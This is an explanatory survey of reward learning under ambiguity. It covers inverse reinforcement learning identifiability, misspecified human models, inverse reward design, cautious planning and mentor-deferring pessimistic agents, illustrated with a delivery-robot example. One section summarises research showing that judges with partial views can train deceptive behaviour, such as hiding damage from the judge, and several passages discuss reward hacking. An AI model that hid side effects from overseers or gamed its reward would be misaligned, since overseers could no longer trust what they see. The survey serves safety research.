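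**Redistribution among successor states** changes the rewards for an uncertain action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Suppose a robot crossing a smooth floor stays upright 90% of the time and slips 10% of the time. The true reward is 0 for staying upright and −10 for slipping, an average of −1. A reward of −2 for staying upright and +8 for slipping also averages −1. Someone deciding whether to cross considers only the average, so the decision is the same under both rewards. A system could therefore watch a million crossings without learning which result people dislike.

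A judge would settle the question immediately by comparing a clip of a slip with a clip of a safe crossing. According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguities shown in the table remain even with unlimited data from one environment.

| Source | Shaping | Redistribution | What else stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips, with random mistakes | No | No | Moves that are impossible in training |
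| Comparisons of whole trips, with random mistakes | Yes, if all starting states have equal potential | No | Moves that no trip can reach |
| Demonstrations with random mistakes | Yes | Yes | Moves that no trip can reach |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Yes | Yes | Any change that keeps the same actions best where the expert goes, and most rewards elsewhere |

The result for clips depends on the strong assumptions that judges compare clips of different lengths, including an empty one, and that their mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If all clips are the same length, adding 2 to the delivery robot's reward at every step, which turns its −1 per step into +1, would fit the judges' comparisons just as well. But if a trip ends on delivery, the robot would then earn more by taking longer.

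Judges' mistakes are also useful. A judge who prefers one clip 98% of the time probably sees a larger difference between the clips than one who prefers it 55% of the time. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the clips, which may not be enough to determine whether a safe, mediocre route is better than a gamble between a good one and a bad one.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from a data source leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the source does. The footprints on a campus result from people's behaviour, so they cannot rule out any reward function that a complete record of that behaviour would leave possible.

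Partial identifiability is different from lack of coverage. Seeing a person choose a route on one training map that includes the unfamiliar cell would largely settle that cell's value. The training data already covers the slippery floor fully, but the ambiguity remains. A designer who mistakes this for a coverage problem will collect more crossings of the same floor instead of the different kind of evidence needed.

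### Using the reward in a new environment

Redistribution does no harm as long as the floor stays the same. Suppose rain raises the chance of slipping to 50%. Each reward below fits the demonstrations from the dry floor perfectly.

| Reward for staying upright | Reward for slipping | Average on the dry floor | Average on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | −10 (true) | −1 | −5 |
| −2 | 8 | −1 | 3 |
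| −26.25 | 226.25 | −1 | 100 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the possible results of an action in some state have different probabilities in the new environment than in training, some reward fits the training data and gives that action any chosen average reward in the new environment. Finding it means solving two linear equations, one that fixes the average under the old probabilities and one that sets the average under the new ones. A solution always exists because the two sets of probabilities differ.

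The theorem applies to every source that can be computed from the expected total reward of each action in each state. This includes demonstrations by a perfect expert and by an expert who makes random mistakes under either of the two standard models. The theorem does not apply to comparisons of clips, because a judge can respond to the slip itself. But comparisons still give no information about results that were impossible in training, such as the floor giving way.

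Skalse and Abate (2023) conclude in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no standard model of demonstrations guarantees that the learned reward will have the same best policies as the true one if the dynamics or the discount rate changes. The dynamics are the probabilities of each action's results, and researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. Changing where the robot starts does not cause this problem.

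Several assumptions weaken these results:

- **The reward ignores where an action leads.** If it depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. But Skalse and Abate point out that a form of potential shaping survives, in which the potential is averaged over the possible results. That average uses the training probabilities, so the shaping may stop being harmless when they change.
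- **The system sees people in several environments.** Someone who crosses the dry floor but avoids the wet one reveals that slipping is bad. Skalse and colleagues recommend data from multiple environments for this reason.
- **The learning method favours plausible rewards.** The theorem proves that a reward of 226.25 for slipping fits the data, but not that any learning method would choose it. If the true reward is probably simple in some known way and the method looks for rewards of that kind, the prospects are better.
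- **The new environment is only slightly different.** Skalse and Abate require exactly the same best policies. They expect that small changes would usually leave the policies similar, but did not analyse this case in 2023.

If the probabilities of an action's results will change after training, demonstrations from one environment are a weak basis for learning the reward, however many there are.

### Telling wants from mistakes

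So far, we have assumed that the system has a correct model of how reward leads to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide a person into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the system already has perfect information about the person's behaviour, so watching for longer cannot help.

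Someone who always walks around the unfamiliar cell may dislike it and plan well. They may also love walking on it but reliably choose the worst route for doing so, or want nothing and walk that way out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

Whatever policy the system adopts, some reward function it cannot rule out would give that policy at least half the largest regret possible in the environment.

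The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Some absurd explanations contain almost nothing else:

- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero everywhere
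- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward multiplied by −1

No explanation can be much shorter than these. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the true reward from its exact opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds very little to the program's length.

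The last step of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that a sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones because it must specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the proofs assume a language in which a few basic operations are short.

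The usual reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann accept, is that nobody has to rely on behaviour alone. They observe that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A machine could be given similar assumptions, some of which are supported by evidence from outside the behaviour in question. For example, an experimenter who pays people to reach a known goal can measure how they go wrong.

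*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to build knowledge of how people behave into reward learning. Some models allow for people's attitudes to risk, or for how they discount future rewards. In experiments by other researchers, a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the learned reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved. Learning people's biases from data has proved difficult in practice.

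The model of behaviour can also be imperfect. Skalse and Abate (2023) calculate how wrong it can be before the best policies change. A system that assumes occasional random mistakes will still learn the right best policies for the training environment if the person's most frequent actions in each state are the best ones. A system that assumes perfect behaviour has no such tolerance. The first system can still learn the wrong policies if the person habitually chooses the second-best action.

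For the delivery robot, it is safe to assume that people do not step in wet concrete on purpose. The problem is harder when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of choices between gambles in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In such cases, the assumption about mistakes largely determines the reward the system infers.

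### Being wrong about the person's options

A choice is informative only in relation to the alternatives, so *reward-rational choice* models include a list of the options the person had. That list may be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when the robot assumes a different set of options from the one the person chose from. The expected regret from this error is zero in some cases, but in others the error is particularly damaging.

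The two routes show how much the type of error matters. In each case below, the robot believes the person could have taken either route.

| What happened | Correct conclusion | The robot's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The short route was closed, so the person took the long one | No evidence about the cell | 55 to 1 that it is dangerous |
| The long route was closed, so the person crossed the cell | No evidence about the cell | Almost 9 million to 1 that it is harmless |

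The robot wastes 4 points on every trip if the first conclusion is wrong, but if the second is wrong, it drives into wet concrete and loses 16 points compared with the long route. The model is also far more confident in the second conclusion, because it treats voluntarily entering a cell worth −20 as almost impossible. Adding an imagined route much worse than the others, such as a 20-step detour over familiar ground, would have almost no effect.

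*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* suggests choosing the robot's assumed options so as to limit the damage. It also suggests that the robot could check those options with the person when a choice looks unrealistic.

People who write reward functions can be wrong about what a machine's actions do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants a machine to press the switch that leads to a safe state but has confused it with one that leads to an unsafe state. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore makes the machine press the wrong switch.

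Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases no single reward suits both the machine as the designer imagines it and the machine as it is, so any method that looks for one will fail in those cases. They propose instead inferring which states the designer expected the machine to reach or avoid, and planning accordingly. The theorem doesn't show how common these cases are, but designers do commonly misunderstand what a machine's actions do, and a designer who doesn't know what an action does is unlikely to have written a penalty for its side effects.

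### What judges cannot see

Judges who compare behaviour can penalise a side effect only if they know about it. Suppose the short delivery route passes behind a wall, where the robot knocks over a flowerpot worth 10 points. The true scores are −13 for the short route and −7 for the long one. A judge who sees only the number of steps scores the routes −3 and −7, and prefers the short one 98% of the time. The learned reward will reproduce these judgements accurately, and collecting more of them will not reveal the flowerpot.

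A suspicious judge may do better. A judge who thinks there is a 50% chance of breakage behind the wall values the short route at −8 and prefers the long one 73% of the time. At a 40% chance, the judge is indifferent between the two routes. The learned reward therefore depends on what the judge imagines happening out of sight.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem for language models trained on human feedback. If judges see everything and make mistakes in the standard random way, their choices are enough to recover the true total reward of each behaviour. If they see only part of what happened, training can produce deceptive behaviour, which makes results look better than they are, and *overjustifying* behaviour, in which the model accepts a lower true reward to make a good impression.

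Both could occur on the delivery route. Knocking over the flowerpot behind the wall instead of in plain view raises the judged score by 10 points but benefits no one. A robot that left the pot alone might also spend two extra steps showing a suspicious judge that it was intact, which would raise the judged score and lower the true one.

One remedy is to model what the judge could see and what the judge believed about the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* found in proof-of-concept experiments that this can improve performance. But its analysis assumes that the system knows the judge's beliefs, and the paper acknowledges major conceptual difficulties. Moving the camera is simpler, if the designers know where to point it.

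### When judges reward a means as an end

Even judges who see everything may give misleading answers, because they think about what will happen next. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook more vegetables if she enjoys them more, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

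The same ambiguity affects comparisons of short clips. Suppose one clip ends with the robot at the customer's door, parcel in hand, and another ends with the robot still in the yard. Neither clip shows a delivery, but a judge prefers the first because one is about to follow. The Bradley-Terry formula, as commonly used, counts only the reward within each clip, so the reward model learns to reward standing at the door even when no delivery follows.

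*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* considers judges who compare single moves from the same starting state and choose according to what they expect to happen afterwards. It proves that, with unlimited data, the learned reward for each state equals the state's long-term value plus a constant. The model therefore rewards being in a state according to how promising that state is. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and long-term value.

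This differs from the harmless shaping in the yard example, where the robot got 9 points for reaching the door and lost 10 for leaving. A reward for being at a promising state has no such deduction, so the robot can collect it again at every step.

The paper's example of an agent that never moves on from an intermediate goal, described earlier, shows how much this can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step it stays there, the real goal is worth 20 points, and the agent has a 1-in-15 chance per step of leaving the ordinary state that follows. The best policy then averages about 1.1 points per step. The reward learned from these comparisons keeps the agent at the intermediate goal, where it averages −1 point per step, the worst possible average.

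The paper also discusses a similar failure in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

The paper identifies two warning signs: a rewarding state that the agent cannot revisit often, and a promising but unrewarding state that it can stay in or easily return to. Delivery has both, because the robot can deliver each parcel only once but can wait at the door all day. Designers could account for the judge's expectations when modeling the judge's choices, but the paper warns that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult.

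### Preferences left in the state of the world

People often forget to mention a preference because the world already satisfies it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to infer preferences that a written reward leaves out. In its example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to say that it should not break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact even though she has been walking around the room for some time, and she would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about vases.

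The method considers every history that could have led to the present state. For each candidate reward θ, it adds up the probabilities of these histories:

$$P(\text{present state} \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in it}} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

The probability of each history comes from a model in which Alice usually, but not always, chooses the better action. The method selects the θ that best explains the present state, given a prior over rewards. It then adds this inferred reward to the written reward, which has an adjustable weight. If a carpet in the room would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it, the present state contains little evidence about that preference.

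Shah and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives in small grid environments. One followed the written reward literally. Another added a penalty for changing the features of the starting state, and the third added a penalty for making other states harder to reach.

| Environment | Written reward only | Penalty for changed features | Penalty for lost access to states | Inference from the state |
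|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no written task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a new battery, omitted from the written reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

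In the toy train environment, the penalty for changed features made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the battery environment, both penalties discouraged a change that Alice wanted. The inference method inferred that she wanted the train to run, because one battery was missing and the train was still running. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since the two preferences explained the scene almost equally well. This mistake did no harm there, but it might matter in a room where batteries had another use.

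The method fails in the last row. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so the robot could not infer her preferences from finding it intact. The inferred penalty for breaking it was close to zero, and the robot walked through it.

Surprisingly, the robot avoided the vase when it was given less information. Shah and colleagues replaced Alice's known starting point with equal probabilities for every possible starting state, so some of the possible histories had her walking past the vase. This produced the right behaviour in the test, but the extra evidence came from routes Alice had not taken.

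The robot must also estimate how long Alice has been there. If it overestimates the time, an intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about vases, so the robot still tends to learn what to avoid. But it may miss tasks she wants done. If it believes she has had 100 steps, two apples in a basket suggest that she isn't very interested in apples. If the robot underestimates the time, it remains uncertain about most of her preferences. In these tests, bad estimates reduced performance towards that of the written reward alone, but not below it.

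The experiments relied on strong assumptions. Researchers gave the robot an exact model of its environment and chose the features that a reward could depend on, including the number of broken vases. The robot could discover that Alice cared about one of these features, but not that the researchers had left one out. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later relaxed some of these assumptions by training models to represent features and to simulate people's actions backwards in time. Given a single state produced by an expert policy, its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a simulated robot.

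Inference from the state of the world also tends to favour leaving things as they are, while a task usually requires changing something. Shah and colleagues handled this conflict by adding the inferred reward to the task reward, and suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do. They also point out that some conditions people value have nothing to do with human effort. People need oxygen in the atmosphere but did not act to keep it there, so this method would not infer that a machine should leave it alone.

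## Keeping several possible rewards and planning cautiously

The evidence about a reward often fits several candidate reward functions. A system can keep them all and assign each a probability, but it needs a way to work out those probabilities and a rule for choosing an action when the best action depends on which candidate is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed both for rewards that a designer has written by hand.

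### From a written reward to its possible meanings

Inverse reward design starts with a model of how the designer chooses a proxy reward. She has a true reward in mind and a training map on which she expects the robot to work. For each proxy she considers, she imagines how a robot optimising it would behave on that map and judges the behaviour by the true reward. The better the behaviour, the more likely she is to write that proxy.

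The model describes each trajectory by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps or of grass cells crossed. A reward is a list of weights *w*, one for each feature, and the score of a trajectory, *w* · φ, is the sum of each feature times its weight. Suppose the designer wrote the weights *w̃*, and a robot that optimises them on the training map produces the average features φ̃. If *w* is the true reward, the probability that she would write *w̃* is

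$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

The parameter β sets how good she is at choosing proxies. The numbers she wrote enter the formula only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce. Two proxies that produce the same behaviour on the training map are therefore equally probable, however much their numbers differ.

*Z*(*w*) is the normalising constant. It adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written, so that the probabilities total 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate after the robot has read the written reward:

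$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

A small example shows the effect of *Z*. On the training map, a robot can take a 4-step shortcut that crosses two grass cells or a 6-step dirt path. The designer can write "minus 1 per step", which sends the robot over the grass, or add a penalty for grass, which sends it along the path. She adds the penalty. The robot considers two candidates for the true value of a grass cell, 0 and −3, and sets β to 1.

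| | Grass worth 0 | Grass worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| True score of the dirt path | −6 | −6 |
| True score of the lawn | −4 | −10 |
| Numerator for the proxy she wrote | e⁻⁶ | e⁻⁶ |
| Probability that she writes it | 12% | 98% |

The numerators are equal because the dirt path contains no grass. All the information therefore comes from the comparison with the proxy she rejected, which enters through *Z*. The written penalty shifts the odds by a factor of about 8 in favour of −3.

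With real rewards, *Z* takes a lot of computation, because the designer could have written infinitely many proxies and finding the behaviour each one leads to means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each of them, and sums the results, including the result for the candidate *w* itself. The second sums over trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans with the written reward on the training map, treats the resulting behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations. A robot built to trust the designer more uses a larger β.

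### Terrain that was missing, and terrain she overlooked

Lava can be added as another feature. If the training map has no lava, the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of *Z*, so it drops out, as the weight on the unfamiliar cell did in the two-route example. If the robot's prior also treats lava as unrelated to the other terrains, its beliefs about lava are the same after it reads the reward as before. This holds even if the designer's formula contains a number for lava, since any other number would have produced the same behaviour on the training map.

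The same formula handles an oversight much worse when the overlooked thing was on the training map. Suppose the map in the delivery example had included the unfamiliar cell, and the designer had written "minus 1 per step" without noticing that this sends the robot across it. If her alternative was a proxy that sends the robot around the cell, the formula shifts the odds by almost 9 million to 1 towards the cell being harmless, as much as if she had chosen to walk across it herself. With β at 0.1, the shift is only about 3.6 to 1, so the result depends heavily on a parameter that somebody has to choose.

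Inverse reward design protects against unanticipated states better than against unspecified values. If the designer wrote her reward for a room with a vase in it, and that reward leads the robot to crash through the vase, the robot will infer that she didn't mind losing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's mistakes is simple, and suggest models that allow for systematic mistakes.

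### Averaging or planning for the worst

Suppose the robot now gives the cell a 10% chance of being worth −20 and a 90% chance of being worth 0. It could average over the two possibilities or plan for the worse one. *Conditional value at risk* is a middle option that averages over only a chosen percentage of the worst outcomes, which is 20% in this example.

| Rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
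|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | −5 | −7 | Short |
| Average over the worst 20% of cases | −13 | −7 | Long |
| Worst case | −23 | −7 | Long |

Averaging gives the same choice as a single estimate of −2 for the cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that a robot that maximises expected reward behaves as if the average reward were the true one, so representing uncertainty has no effect on what it does.

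A robot that maximises average reward takes the long route once the chance of the −20 penalty exceeds 20%, because the short route gains only 4 points. Deliveries on familiar ground don't change that chance, so the robot's choice depends entirely on the prior. If one engineer sets the prior at 19% and another at 21%, their robots will take different routes.

The worst case depends on which candidates the robot considers, not on how probable they are. If someone adds a candidate in which the cell is worth −1,000, the robot will walk a thousand steps to avoid that cell, however improbable the candidate is. In practice the robot takes the worst case over a random sample of candidates, so it can also be too incautious if the sample misses one that matters. A sample of 10 misses a candidate with a 10% probability about 35% of the time, while a sample of 50 misses it about 0.5% of the time.

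*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) lets the user mix the average with the conditional value at risk. If the delivery robot mixes the average with the worst 10% of cases, it crosses the cell only when the average has more than 8/9 of the weight. The paper reports better overall performance than earlier methods that used only the average or only the worst case, but the user still has to choose the mixture.

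### Where to put the zero

A less obvious weakness of worst-case planning is that adding the same amount to every route's score under one possible reward can change which route the robot chooses. A robot that averages over the possible rewards would still choose the same route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. Subtracting the second action's features from both leaves the difference between the actions unchanged, but the second action's features are now all zero, so it scores 0 under every candidate reward. If some candidates rank the first action higher and others rank the second higher, the first action's worst-case score is negative, and the cautious robot picks the second. If the first action's features were subtracted instead, the robot would pick the first.

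The same thing happens with the delivery routes. If we score both routes relative to the short one, the short route always gets 0, and the long route gets −4 if the cell is harmless and +16 if it is wet concrete. The worst cases are then 0 for the short route and −4 for the long one, so a robot that picks the route with the better worst case drives across the cell. The −23 and −7 in the table above led to the long route only because those scores were measured from a different zero.

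A cautious planner therefore needs a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three.

- **The initial state.** Every candidate gives the robot's starting state a score of 0. If the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The training behaviour.** The average features from the training map score 0. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce the mixture of terrain it would have met there.
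- **The other available trajectories.** Each candidate's scores are relative to how much reward the map offers under that candidate. If the two routes are the only ones, the short route scores about 0 or −16 and the long one about −4 or 0.

All three send the delivery robot around the cell. They differ more when no familiar route exists, because a robot that measures from its initial state may then stay where it is.

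*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the demonstrator as the reference. Where the candidate rewards conflict, the safest choice is to behave as the demonstrator did, because the difference in score is then zero under all of them. The policy can do better than the demonstrator by going more often to states that are good under all the candidates and less often to those that are bad under all of them. The delivery robot can therefore find faster routes over known ground while avoiding the strange cell, as people did.

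### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the inference and the cautious planning together in Lavaland, a grid with dirt, grass, target cells and lava. The robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, with dirt and grass in about the same proportions as in training. The researchers compared the share of runs in which the robot entered lava when it used their method and when it took the written reward literally.

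In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors whose readings agreed on every training cell. On the test map, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A designer could have based the reward on either sensor with the same result in training, so the cautious robot preferred targets that both sensors recognised. The method reduced visits to lava in both versions.

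The harder versions had no indicator for lava. Instead, each cell produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. In one version the designer collected 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains and fitted a linear formula that gave about +1 to targets, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. Many other sets of 50 weights would have led to the same behaviour in training but given lava very different values. Because the candidates varied so much on lava, the cautious robot avoided it. The results were close to those from the versions with indicators.

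In the other version, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and wrote a reward for the labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, which attracted the literal robot. The method also had more trouble estimating its uncertainty, because its inference relied on the classifier's labels for the terrain. This is the more worrying result, since the engineer in the paper's opening example builds her robot this way.

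Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways for the robot to plan cautiously. It could find the worst candidate for the trip as a whole, or find a separate worst candidate at every step. Suppose either of two strange cells might be worth −20, but never both. A trip across both has a worst case of −20 by the first method and −40 by the second. The second method is more pessimistic than any single candidate justifies, but it was substantially more reliable. The researchers think this is because the robot had only a limited sample of candidates. For each dangerous terrain, the second method needs at least one candidate that penalises it, while the first needs a single candidate that penalises them all.

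The training behaviour worked best as a reference point. The researchers attribute this to the two maps being similar, which usually left a familiar kind of route open. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

### A lower bound on a policy's score

The same candidate rewards can be used to check a finished policy. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) looked for a number that the policy's true score exceeds with 95% probability.

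The main obstacle was computing time. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to work out the best behaviour under each candidate reward function before it can judge how well that candidate explains the demonstrations. For an Atari game, this took more than 10 hours of training per candidate. Brown and colleagues instead used rankings of 12 demonstrations of mediocre play and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to each of the 66 pairs. The formula needs only the total reward of each demonstration, so it requires no planning.

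They also trained a neural network to summarise each game screen in a small set of features, then froze it, so only the weights on these features remained uncertain. They stored the demonstrations' feature totals in advance, which let a laptop generate 100,000 candidates in about 5 minutes. To evaluate a policy, they added up its features once, multiplied the totals by each candidate's weights, and took the 5th percentile of the resulting scores as the bound.

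The predicted scores below are on the learned reward's own scale, which differs from the game's.

| Game | Policy | Average prediction | 95% lower bound | Actual game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | Best of four partly trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| *Beam Rider* | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| *Breakout* | Best of four partly trained policies | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
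| *Breakout* | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| *Breakout* | Never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In *Beam Rider*, a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps. If a learned reward gives a little for every step, the total becomes very large, so the average prediction ranks this policy first. The lower bound on the predicted total shows the risk, because some candidate rewards give the same policy a very low total.

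The bound is misleading in *Breakout*, where it ranks the policy that never releases the ball above the one that plays extremely well. The best demonstration had scored only 32, and none had reached the upper layers of bricks, so the rankings didn't rule out that the player should hit only the lower layers. Brown and colleagues added one game by each of the two policies to the ranking and repeated the inference. The bound then rose to 289 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. A low bound may therefore mean that a policy is dangerous, or only that it is unlike anything people have judged.

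A percentile also doesn't reflect dangers rarer than its cutoff. With a 10% chance of wet concrete, the 5th percentile for the short route is −23. With a 4% chance, that percentile is −3, the same as if there were no wet concrete. The average over the worst 5% of cases would still reflect the 4% chance, at −19.

The 95% also applies only if the rest of the model is right. All the candidates share the same frozen features. If those features do not distinguish a harmless screen from a harmful one, every candidate will give the two screens the same score, and the bound will be wrong despite the stated 95%.

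### Larger problems and rougher probabilities

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning in a different way. Their method, QVIRL, learns probabilities for *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and acting as well as possible afterwards. Calculating Q-values from a reward requires planning, but the reverse takes only a subtraction:

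$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \times (\text{expected } Q\text{-value of the best next action})$$

QVIRL represents uncertainty about Q-values with bell curves. A neural network can fit these quickly, but they only approximate the true probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues present QVIRL as the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in *Pong* and 701 in *Space Invaders*, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that keeps a single estimate.

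QVIRL's probabilities were checked on 100 random grids of 64 cells, where the demonstrations covered at most 25 states. Its 90% ranges contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with only 52% for an earlier fast method. A second test compared policies that maximised the average score with cautious ones that maximised the average over the worst 10% of cases. In the table, 0 is the score for random behaviour and 100 is the score for the best policy under the true reward.

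| Source of the candidates | Policy | True score | Average over candidates | Worst 10% of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, nearly exact sampling | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slow, nearly exact sampling | Cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With nearly exact sampling, cautious planning raised performance in the worst cases by 2.2 points and lowered average performance by 4.4. With QVIRL, it raised worst-case performance by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, and lowered the average by almost 17. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the middle of the distribution better than its extremes. Cautious planning depends on the extremes, so it may need more accurate probabilities than averaging does.

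QVIRL also learns its uncertainty only in states it has data for. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states the expert did not visit, for example by letting the partly trained policy explore. This helps with neglected parts of a known environment, but no one can collect examples of unforeseen states.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against all rewards that correlate sufficiently with the proxy, without assigning probabilities to them. This protects the policy only if the true reward is in that set, so the required correlation must be low enough to include the true reward but high enough that the policy can still do something useful. A positive correlation alone is a weak requirement, since most of the proxies Pan and colleagues tested kept one.

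Another option is to use the written reward as a first draft. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on this draft, asks people to compare the results with those of a reference policy, and corrects the reward only where it was too high. In Pan and colleagues' test environments, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from comparisons alone. The method looks for the draft's mistakes by letting a policy exploit them, which is safe in a simulation.

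### Assuming the worst about anything new

The methods described so far keep a list of possible rewards for a world the robot mostly understands. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) apply the same idea to complete models of the world. Each model predicts the agent's observations and rewards from everything that has already happened.

Their agent ranks these world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share κ of the total, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. Because such an agent would never explore, it also has a mentor, a person or a trusted policy that can act in its place. The agent hands over control when it estimates that the mentor might do much better, or when all its own actions have a worst-case reward of zero,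 the lowest possible.

The main theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as driving onto the strange cell. Consider a doomsday model that matches the true world exactly until *E* happens and predicts zero reward forever after. As long as *E* has not happened, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can change the odds between them. If κ is high enough to keep the doomsday model in the set, the worst case of any action that causes *E* is zero. The agent then chooses another action or lets the mentor decide. The probability that it never causes *E* for the first time by its own choice is at least

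$$1 - \frac{1-\kappa}{w_E}$$

where *w_E* is the prior probability of the doomsday model. If that is 1 in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires κ to be 0.9999999.

Nobody has to describe *E* to the agent or know that it is dangerous. The theorem covers every event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. It assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that real rewards stay above zero by some fixed margin. The guarantee applies only to an event's first occurrence. If the mentor has already driven onto the cell once without harm, this refutes that doomsday model and the agent may follow. Likewise, once the mentor has broken a vase, the theorem no longer rules out the agent breaking another.

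Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. It can even do better, as when a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns twice as much reward. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more often, since neither action is new. Cohen and Hutter do not establish how long this takes, and they offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, because comparing so many world-models takes far too much computation.

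*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward of −*L* as possible, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from trying anything new but could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's highest expected score falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

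The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentor knows. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero. They also give the rate at which it shrinks, which the earlier work did not. The expected number of safety handovers has a fixed but high upper limit, which is about 460,000 steps when *L* is 999, the discount rate is 0.99 and the prior probability of the true world is 1%.

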